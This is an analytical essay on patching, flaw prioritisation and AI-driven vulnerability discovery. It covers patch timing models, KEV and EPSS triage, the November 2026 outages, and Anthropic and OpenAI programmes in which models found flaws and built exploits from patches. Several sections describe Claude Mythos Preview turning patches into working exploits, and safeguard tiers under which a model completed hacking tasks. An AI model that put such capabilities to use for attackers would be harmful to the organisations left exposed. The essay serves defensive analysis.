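In the 1990s administrators usually had to hear about a patch on a mailing list, find the right file and install it by hand, and many never did. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. The following January Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft employees that security should come before new features. The company stopped most work on new Windows code for about two months while some 8,500 staff took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

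In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, now known as Patch Tuesday. This let administrators reserve time for testing and installation, and Adobe later chose the same day. But a patch finished the day after Patch Tuesday may wait about a month, and attackers also know when to expect new patches to study.

Automatic updates went further by taking the decision away from the user. Google launched its Chrome browser in 2008 with updates that installed themselves in the background. Frei and Duebendorfer (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, found that three weeks after a new version came out, 97% of Chrome's active users had it, against 85% for Firefox, which asked first, and 24% for Opera, which left users to download and install it themselves. Phones followed with mixed results. Apple can send an update straight to every iPhone it supports,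 but on many Android phones Google's patch has to pass through the handset maker, and sometimes the mobile network, before it reaches the owner.

### Most break-ins came after the patch

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) uses break-ins reported to CERT/CC to follow three flaws of the 1990s, in a web server script, a mail server and the software that looks up domain names. Most of the break-ins came after a patch was available. Reports rose steeply once somebody published a script that automated the attack, because people who could not have written an exploit could run one.

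A follow-up study in 2001 found that the same formula fitted all three flaws:

*C* = *I* + *S*√*M*

*C* is the total number of incidents reported so far, *M* is the time since attacks began, and *I* and *S* are constants for each flaw. If *I* is zero and 100 incidents occur in the first month, the total reaches 200 after four months and 300 after nine. Two-thirds of those 300 incidents come after the first month, by which time a careful administrator has long since installed the patch. The data cover old flaws and come from voluntary reports, but the slow decline in new incidents fits the history of Conficker, whose victims took years to clean up their machines.

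### When a patch does the damage

Installing a patch immediately is risky because patches can break things. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs that risk against the risk of a break-in. The risk of a faulty patch falls as other people install it and report problems, but the risk of a break-in grows with each day of waiting. The paper concludes from the record of past patches that the best times to install one were 10 and 30 days after release.

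A simplified version of their reasoning shows how much the answer depends on the attackers. Let *B* be the expected cost of faults in a patch on the day it comes out, *τ* the number of days over which that cost shrinks to about a third, and *a* the expected cost of break-ins for each day of delay. Waiting *t* days costs

*B* exp(−*t*/*τ*) + *at*

which is lowest at

*t* = *τ* ln(*B*/(*aτ*))

Suppose *τ* is ten days and a new patch has a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 outage, so *B* is $10,000. If each day of delay brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million break-in, *a* is $100. The company should wait 23 days, at a total expected cost of $3,300. If AI makes break-ins ten times as likely, the company should install the patch immediately, and its expected cost rises to $10,000.

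It could do better by first trying the patch on 1% of its machines for a day. If the trial catches four out of five faulty patches, the expected cost falls to about $3,100, even though the other machines stay exposed that day. Such trials become more valuable as attackers get faster.

The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on 19 July 2024. Its program on customers' computers automatically loaded an update containing new instructions for recognising attacks. The instructions referred to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so it read memory it should not have touched and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The update fixed no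 flaw, so it was not a patch, but a bad patch sent to every machine at once could do the same damage. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

### Why machines stay unpatched

Testing takes time because a large organisation runs software that nobody else has. A hospital may have to check that a Windows patch doesn't break the program that controls a scanner, and wait for the scanner's maker to approve the patch. Installing it usually requires a restart, and some factories and power stations stop their machines for maintenance only once or twice a year. Devices that their makers have abandoned, such as the television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet, may never get a patch.

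Owners also can't patch software they don't know they have. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax told its staff to patch Apache Struts, a set of tools for building websites, within 48 hours. Its scans missed a vulnerable server, which attackers used from May to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing, caused the same problem on a far larger scale in December 2021. Dontje (2026) recalls in *There's only so much code* that it was in nearly every environment but did not show up in the usual inventories, so companies had to find out whether they used it before they could do anything else. Official US reviewers expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer.

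Organisations have most reason to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Even so, Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of these flaws, and that about 8% were still open after a year. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026, about a third of the flaws listed as exploited dated from 2025 or earlier. For many victims, then, the patch had existed for months, and releasing it sooner would not have helped.

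### How soon attacks begin

Several companies publish a time to exploit, but they measure it differently. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, counts from the release of the patch and estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The security company Rapid7 counts from public disclosure. For 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026, it found an average of three days, with 71% of the exploitation starting in the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* ends the count when a flaw enters the KEV catalogue, which can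 be well after the first attack.

| Source and period | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Patch | First known attack | Mean −7 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Public disclosure | Start of exploitation | Average 3 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Disclosure | KEV listing | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 days |

A few extreme cases can make the average time from patch to first attack negative, even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the patch, while spies start using a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, yet an organisation that installs every patch within four days is safe from nine of the ten. A few slow cases can also pull an average far in the other direction, as in Rapid7's figures, where the median is five days and the mean is 28.5.

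Mandiant's figure comes from the break-ins it investigated, and Kutscher discusses it alongside espionage against VPN gateways and routers, where zero-days are common. Averages of time to exploit also leave out flaws that nobody exploits. The first attack may come long before most others. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before there was a complete patch, and three more began using it afterwards, so the patch came too late for the first victims but could still protect everyone else.

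Even so, the fastest attacks come too soon for anyone who patches monthly. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, reports attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and on the programming tool Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes.

### An exploit for $2,000

In June 2026, Anthropic tested how quickly a model can turn a patch into an exploit. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview security patches from January and February, after its training data ends, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic reports that the model used 18 patches for the Firefox browser to build eight exploits that ran an attacker's code. The model then worked on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model had to compare the compiled programs from before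 and after each patch.

Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. For eight flaws, it also built a full exploit that gave someone with a limited account complete control of the machine. The slowest exploit took 5.7 hours (Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026)). The eight cost about $15,700 in computing, or just under $2,000 each.

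The 2008 system built by Brumley and colleagues could not build full exploits like these. However, the Windows exploits help only an intruder who already has some access, and the model failed to produce a full exploit for more than half of the patches in each test. Anthropic's public models also built some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards. Stronger models have appeared since June, so these figures probably understate what an attacker with the best tools could do now.

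### A thousand flaws a month

The same ability to find flaws has given defenders far more patches to install. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted every flaw that Microsoft disclosed in its own products through November.

| Month | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Marked exploited, 2025 | Marked exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July | 137 | 662 | 1 | 3 |
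| August | 116 | 457 | 0 | 1 |
| September | 94 | 998 | 0 | 2 |
| October | 180 | 1,475 | 2 | 1 |
| November | 71 | 1,115 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,178** | **5,552** | **23** | **21** |

Other counts differ slightly because some cover only Patch Tuesday itself. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives a count of 1,093 vulnerabilities for the November release, 63 of which Microsoft rated critical.

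Installing patches takes less work than the number of flaws suggests. A Windows laptop gets every Windows fix in one cumulative update, whether there are 100 or 1,000. Adobe patched 174 flaws on the same day in October, but Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists them in 11 bulletins, one for each product. The extra work comes mainly from products that people patch separately, such as SharePoint and database servers, and from software that a company wrote itself.

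Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to work with some 3,000 of its own technical staff on flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found (Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). Its chief executive put the third-quarter cost at a couple of hundred million dollars or more. Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, points out that this sum includes work against money laundering, so the cost of patching alone is unknown. Few organisations could hire on that scale.

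Attacks have grown much more slowly than disclosures. Rosendahl, of Cisco's Talos group, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. The catalogue had already grown by 30% the year before, so the acceleration is small. By Talos's count, attackers had used one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release when it came out. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Help Net Security that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized", and only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described attackers using AI.

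These figures are more reassuring about the past few months than about the next few. Microsoft's "exploited" label mostly records what the company knew when it released a patch, so it provides little information about attackers who study the patch afterwards. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, adds that CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack, so some of this autumn's flaws may still be added to its catalogue. The catalogue also counts flaws rather than victims, so one exploit that breaks into 10,000 companies is a single entry. The figures cited by Talos and Rapid7 end in September or October, before British officials reported the full extent of the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

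### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, the payroll company Workday, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. Many people blamed hurried patches. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bank executives and the NSA gave Congress a similar explanation.

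The evidence links one of the failures to patching. The NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days after staff patched PHP, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had not come back up as expected (Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine of that week's incidents and found no other with an explicit report of security patching.

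Several of the outages had different causes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its outage to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared when planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic was at its peak. Officials told ABC News that the air traffic failure began when work to replace copper wire with fibre at a site in Arkansas flooded an older system with data (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Workday's backup site wrote to its live databases by mistake. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, and neither said whether a security fix was involved. The research chief of Downdetector, a site that collects reports of outages, thought the outages were partly a coincidence and said the trend was falling (Gioino, *'The whole internet screams at once'*, 2026).

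So the week provides little evidence that patching is breaking the economy, but it does show how people react when they suspect it is. If managers start to believe that patches cause outages, they may allow more time for testing, just as attackers are writing exploits faster.

### A hundred repairs a month

Suppose a company's security team can fix 100 flaws a month, each of which needs separate work. The team starts the year with no backlog, but 300 new flaws now arrive every month, and attackers will use three of them, usually within days.

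If the team fixes flaws in order of arrival, it falls behind immediately. A flaw that arrives at the end of March waits six months, because 900 flaws have arrived by then and the team doesn't finish fixing them until the end of September. By the end of the year, the team has fixed 1,200 flaws, which covers only those that arrived through April. It has fixed 12 of the 36 that attackers used, nearly all of them months too late, and the other 24 are still open.

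The team would do much better to start with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. It can first patch anything in the KEV catalogue, because those flaws are known to have been exploited. For the rest it can use EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. The better-known CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not predict attacks. Digital Today cites a test on 28,377 flaws in which a filter combining KEV, EPSS and CVSS cut the urgent list by 95% and still caught 85.6% of the flaws that attackers used.

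In the example, the filter leaves 15 urgent flaws a month, which the team can fix as they arrive. Over the year, these include about 31 of the 36 flaws that attackers use. The team spends the rest of its time on other flaws and fixes about 30% of them.

| After one year | In order of arrival | By likelihood of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Flaws waiting | 2,400 | 2,400 |
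| Attacked flaws the team put first | 0 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Attacked flaws still open | 24 | About 4 |

The backlog is equally long in both cases, so its length is a poor measure of the danger. The 85.6% probably overstates how well the filter works, because a filter that includes the KEV catalogue will always catch some exploited flaws only after attackers have used them against the first victims.

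Severity alone would be a poor guide to which flaws to patch first. Cisco Talos (2026) found that about 3,700 flaws had a CVSS score of 9 or more in the first half of 2026, and 95% of these had an EPSS score below 5%. A team that fixes 100 flaws a month would need three years to fix them all. Only 32 had an EPSS score of 50% or more, which is about ten days' work, and 25 of those were already in the KEV catalogue. But the low-scoring flaws could still add up. If each of the roughly 3,500 had a 1% chance of attack, attackers would use about 35 of them, more than the 32 with high scores.

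### Does the ranking survive cheap exploits?

The ranking works because attackers use so few flaws. When a good exploit took weeks of expert work, attackers had to choose carefully, and a program trained on their past choices could predict the next ones. Now that an exploit costs $2,000 and takes a few hours, they can be less selective. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws in Anthropic's Windows test. Those ratings predict what attackers will do, not what is possible, so the test doesn't prove them wrong. But they were partly based on how hard exploits were to write, and writing them has become easier.

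Suppose attackers in the example use 15 flaws a month instead of three, and the extra 12 are spread at random among those the filter marks as safe. The team still fixes nearly all of the original three in time, but it leaves about nine of the other 12 open each month. Before, it left one flaw open every three months.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller change. An attacker with one reliable way through a popular firewall gains little from having many more. Hinton reports Talos's view that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they reuse the same flaws against many organisations. Nearly half of the flaws in Microsoft's November release only raise the privileges of an attacker who is already inside a system, so they don't help anyone break in. The slow growth of the KEV catalogue fits this argument, although Mythos-class tools have been widely available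 for only a few months.

But attackers can respond to the ranking. If most companies quickly fix the flaws at the top of the list, a gang can use a model to build exploits for flaws lower down, and EPSS scores will reflect the change only after the attacks. A team can guard against this by also ranking flaws by properties that don't depend on attackers' habits. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws in Rapid7's report, 34 required no login and no action by a user. A flaw of that kind on a server open to the internet deserves a quick fix even if its EPSS score is low, while the same flaw on a machine that strangers can't reach can usually wait.

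Ranking flaws helps a security team decide which to fix first, but it is better to reduce the number the team has to fix. A company can do this by letting its laptops update themselves and moving its email from its own server to a large provider. This also makes the company more dependent on its suppliers, a risk that CrowdStrike's customers faced in July 2024, when a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers.

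### When the patch comes too late

A company can block an attack before it has a patch. A web application firewall, a filter in front of a web server, can use a rule to reject requests that contain the pattern an exploit needs. Administrators can install the rule in minutes and remove it just as quickly if it blocks customers, so it needs less testing than a patch. Microsoft gives some security companies, including Talos, advance details of the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, so they can have rules ready on the day the patch is released. Dontje says Talos has had to invest more resources to keep up with these notifications.

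Rules of this kind are easier to evade than patches. When Log4j's flaw became public in 2021, firewall operators blocked the text that triggered it, and attackers soon found other ways to write the same instruction. An AI agent could try hundreds of variations in an afternoon. A rule can therefore give defenders a few extra days, but it is a poor permanent fix, especially for old software that will never get a patch.

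Isolation limits what an intruder can do after getting in. If a company divides 1,000 machines into 20 separate networks, a break-in on one machine directly exposes about 50 others instead of 999. Kutscher advises companies to put the strictest limits on the systems that manage all the others, and to keep backups outside the main login system, because ransomware gangs targeted both in 2025. Isolation protects against flaws nobody has discovered yet, but it takes months to set up, and people tend to add exceptions for convenience.

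Exposing fewer services to the internet is often the easiest defence. A firewall's settings page rarely needs to be open to everyone, and an old test server may not need to exist. In July 2026 the software company Progress told customers to shut down one part of its ShareFile file-sharing product because of a security threat. Attackers can't exploit a program while it is switched off, even if it hasn't been patched.

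A late patch can also leave an intruder inside. During attacks on SharePoint that month, researchers warned that companies should replace passwords and keys as well as install the patch, because a thief who has copied a key can keep using it. CISA's catalogue now marks the flaws for which US government agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. That search may matter more than the patch for an organisation that took 55 days to fix a flaw attackers were using after three days.

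## Does AI bug hunting help defenders or attackers more?

AI bug hunting helps defenders more where they fix most of the flaws they find, and attackers more where flaws go unfixed. Browser makers now catch some flaws within days of introducing them, but many open-source projects have long backlogs, and nobody fixes abandoned software. Defenders have also had the strongest models some months before attackers could get similar ones, but many of the flaws they found in that time are still unfixed.

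### Do bugs run out?

Looking for flaws makes a program much safer only if it has a limited number of them. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers fix 80, attackers have 20 left to find. If it has a million, fixing 80 hardly matters, and each published fix can help attackers.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tests whether people are using up the flaws in a program, in which case they should find fewer each quarter. He took nearly 1,700 flaws from a US government database and used the oldest version listed as affected to estimate when each had entered the code. He then tracked discoveries in four operating systems from their release and, separately, discoveries of flaws introduced in the same year. Discoveries didn't clearly decline for any of the four systems, and of the four years he examined, they clearly declined only for flaws introduced in 1999.

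He also questioned whether publishing a flaw was worth the harm. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves, *C*₁ the damage they would do while it was still secret, and *C*₂ the damage after publication, when some people have not installed the patch. Publishing costs *C*₂, while staying silent costs *p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂) on average, so publishing pays only if

*p* > *C*₂ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

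If secret attacks would cost $2 million and attacks after publication $10 million, *p*, the chance of rediscovery, has to exceed 83%. Rescorla thought rediscovery was far less likely than that. But AI makes rediscovery more likely, and automatic updates reduce the damage after publication. If that damage fell to $1 million, *p* would only have to exceed 33%. His formula therefore supports finding and fixing flaws much more strongly today than it did when he wrote.

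In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter reported a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They used its complete record of code changes to trace 140 flaws to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the seven and a half years and 28 in the second (one fell outside the two equal periods). Based on a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of all the old flaws had been found by the end. Progress was slow, however, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws.

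The change records gave Ozment and Schechter much better dates than Rescorla had, because his database often omitted old versions that a flaw affected. They also had data covering a longer period. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only after six years, and Rescorla had about three years of data on two of his four systems. But Windows NT 4.0 showed no clear decline in almost seven years, so the care taken by OpenBSD's developers may also explain part of the difference. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching for flaws, and reports can drop because people are searching less.

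Later evidence supports the OpenBSD result. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. Both programs became safer with age, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Careful people had searched the code for two decades and missed it. Even after one method has found all the flaws it can, a better method may still find plenty, so the old estimates of how many remained are little help in predicting what AI can find.

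### Old code and new code

Microsoft's monthly releases of more than 1,000 fixes mostly repair flaws in old code that AI has made easier to find. Dontje argues that the supply of these flaws is finite. When researchers discovered new kinds of flaw in the past, reports rose sharply and then declined, and the same should happen once developers have repaired the old code and use AI to check new code before release.

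The Linux kernel is an early test. In August 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called unusually large updates the "new normal" and attributed them to AI reviews, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that by November, developers of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, were fixing flaws faster than new reports arrived. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point, but that the trend "may" be starting to reverse.

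Some accounts of his remark say the flood has peaked, but he didn't go that far. Faster fixing in one part of the kernel means its backlog is shrinking, but reports may still be rising elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Review capacity is also a limit. Another article there, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, covers a reviewer who gave up part of the work because of worthless AI-written patches.

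New code also keeps adding flaws, and AI writes a lot of it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of coding tasks. It also cites a warning from the password manager company 1Password that AI-written patches can create new risks.

Whether more code means more danger depends on how fast developers find the new flaws. If a program gains 100 flaws a month and its developers find and fix 5% of its existing flaws each month, the total settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. If AI doubles the new flaws to 200 a month but lets developers fix 25% of the total each month, the total settles at 800. The average flaw then lasts about four months instead of twenty. Chrome may already be moving in this direction. Of five exploitable flaws that OpenAI reported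 in the browser's JavaScript engine, three were only days old when developers fixed them.

An abandoned program gains no new flaws, but nobody fixes the old ones, so better bug-finding tools can only make it more dangerous. Owners of servers running unsupported versions of PHP found this out in October.

### When more searching helps attackers

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 paper by AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can favour attackers at first and defenders later. In an invasion across a long border, for example, if both armies are small, adding soldiers to each helps the invader, who can concentrate them at an unguarded point. Once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border, the invader gains much less from a larger army.

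Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Imagine a program with 1,000 flaws, where attackers and defenders search separately and each side has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw. Defenders manage to fix a share *f* of the flaws they find before an attack. The number of flaws attackers can use is then

*U* = 1,000 × *p*(1 − *fp*)

| Share of found flaws that defenders fix in time | Each side finds 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
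|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 250 | 90 | 0 |
| 80% | 92 | 300 | 252 | 200 |
| 50% | 95 | 375 | 495 | 500 |
| 20% | 98 | 450 | 738 | 800 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of all flaws, and help defenders after that. If repairs are slower and defenders fix only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, the turning point comes later, when each side finds a share *p* = 1/(2*f*) of all flaws. If *f* is one half or less, every improvement in the tools that both sides use gives attackers more usable flaws. Faster repair therefore helps defenders more than finding still more flaws would.

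In the model, each side's finds are independent, but teams with similar AI models tend to find the same flaws. This overlap makes it more important to search first. Suppose both sides can find the same 500 flaws. If the defender finds and fixes them all before the attacker starts, the attacker has none to use. If the attacker searches first, he can use all 500 until the defender fixes them.

Defenders have some natural advantages. A software company has the source code, design documents and tests for its product, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The company can also check each change before any customer runs it, and one repair can protect millions of users if their devices install it automatically.

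Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one working flaw. Rescorla cites an argument by the British security engineer Ross Anderson that finding a single flaw is much easier than finding them all. If an attacker has found ten flaws and the defender has independently fixed 90% of all the flaws in the program, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten works. The advantage shrinks when an attack needs several flaws in a row, such as one to run code in a browser and another to escape the browser's isolation from the rest of the computer. If an attack needs three particular flaws and defenders have fixed half of all flaws, it has a one in eight chance of working.

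An attacker also doesn't have to keep the program working. If a crash spoils one attempt, he can often try again or move on to another target. A defender's patch has to keep the service running for every customer, and this requirement mattered a great deal when researchers had AI agents compete.

### Agents against agents

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built systems that searched large open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted and wrote patches without human help. In the final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. These results show that AI can automate repair as well as discovery, but nobody was attacking the programs, and no customer had to install the patches.

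In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) held 23 matches in which two teams received identical vulnerable servers. Each team ran one AI agent to protect its own server and, at the same time, another to break into the opponent's. The defending agent had the administrator's password, while the attacking agent started with only the target's internet address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

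| Outcome for one team in one match | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other server | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out throughout | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that, by the simplest measure, defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack. But more than half of the successful defenders failed to keep their services fully available. The difference was no longer statistically significant when only defenders who patched a flaw without disrupting services counted as successful.

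The 54.3% is the share of team results with at least one patch, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of flaws patched. A defender could therefore count as successful while leaving other flaws open. Breaking into a server is also a different achievement from patching one flaw, so the 28.3% and 54.3% rates are not directly comparable. The stricter comparison found no significant difference, but with only 46 results, this is weak evidence that the two sides were equal.

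The matches also differed greatly from ordinary conditions. A software company would have searched for the flaws before release, and a real attacker would have had more than 15 minutes. Twelve matches ended in draws, usually because neither side captured anything, and only one attacking agent gained full control of a server. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent framework they tested. Current models are much stronger at both attack and defense.

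### What has happened outside the contests

Attackers have also begun to use AI to find flaws. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that an attacker had built with AI. Defenders stopped it before anyone used it, but the attacker had still found the flaw before the software's maker did. A single case can't show how often that happens, because exploits that nobody catches don't appear in reports.

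By September the effect was visible in wider statistics. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. According to Talos, discovery has so far grown much faster than exploitation.

The Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin provided unusually direct evidence that defenders can make attackers' exploits useless by fixing bugs. Researchers at Pwn2Own win prizes for demonstrating new exploits. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox during a safety test of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, patched it two days before the contest. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. Several skilled teams had apparently relied on the same flaw, so fixing it did far more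 good than fixing a typical one.

Most flaws AI finds are probably worth much less to an attacker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two. Patrick Garrity, who did the count for the security company, takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the flaws may also have been fixed before attackers got to them, and the count can't distinguish between the two explanations.

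### Giving defenders the models first

AI companies can favour defenders by giving them powerful models first, a policy known as staged access. Anthropic adopted it in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software and the open-source programs they depended on. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations.

An Anthropic survey counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the partners found between April and July, The Hacker News reports. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The survey did not cover every partner, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But the 129,000 figure comes from the partners' own accounts and doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed.

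OpenAI's corresponding effort, Daybreak, used its models to examine widely used software, including FreeBSD, where OpenAI confirmed 34 flaws and built seven exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the system. Under Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source projects, the security firm Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects. By June it had found hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches. AI helped most with preparation. Engineers used it to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail, in under a day instead of several weeks. Engineers still had to check the models' findings because many were false alarms.

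Staged access leaves out most defenders. A large bank can apply to join and hire staff to deal with the results, but a volunteer who maintains a library used by thousands of companies may not know that these programmes exist. Even vetted defenders get different amounts of help. Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users at the first level, which is meant for analysing flaws and responding to attacks. At the second level, which is for people authorised to test networks by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. A small hospital with first-level access may therefore be unable to test its own network as an attacker would.

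### Found but not fixed

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found in its scans of open-source software gives the clearest view of what happens after a flaw is discovered. VulnCheck examined the ledger's 2 November update.

| Entry in Anthropic's figures | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
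| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 flaws reported to maintainers as fixed and another 4,866 as still open, which gives a fix rate of about 4%. This is fairer to maintainers than dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%, because they had not heard about most of those findings. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic updates it only occasionally and Garrity found twice as many CVEs by himself. Even if all 442 of those CVEs were fixed flaws from these reports, the rate would be only about 9%.

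That is far below the 50% that defenders need in the simple model before better tools help them. Thousands of these reports are only weeks old, so the rate should rise. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. A company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer, and Microsoft's huge monthly releases suggest that large software makers are fixing far more than the ledger records.

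The growing number of duplicates is also worrying. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report or fix it first. Some duplicates may be repeated reports from Anthropic's own scans, but if many came from other people, they are evidence of how quickly an attacker could find the same flaws.

Checking the reports is a large part of the delay. By 8 October Anthropic had a list of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. The company then released a scanner that open-source projects can request, and the projects check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

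This gets the information to maintainers faster but leaves them to check it. Daniel Stenberg's curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published Anthropic reports by early November, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. The curl results may contradict that figure less than they seem to. People have examined curl intensively for years, so it may have few bugs left, and when a program has few real flaws, false alarms make up a larger share of what a scanner reports.

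### How long is the head start?

Staged access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get an equally capable model. Open-weight models limit how long that advantage can last, because nobody can control who uses them. If they trail closed models by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in July, they should have matched Claude Mythos Preview between August and early November. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September fits that timing, though attackers may have been using models well below Mythos level.

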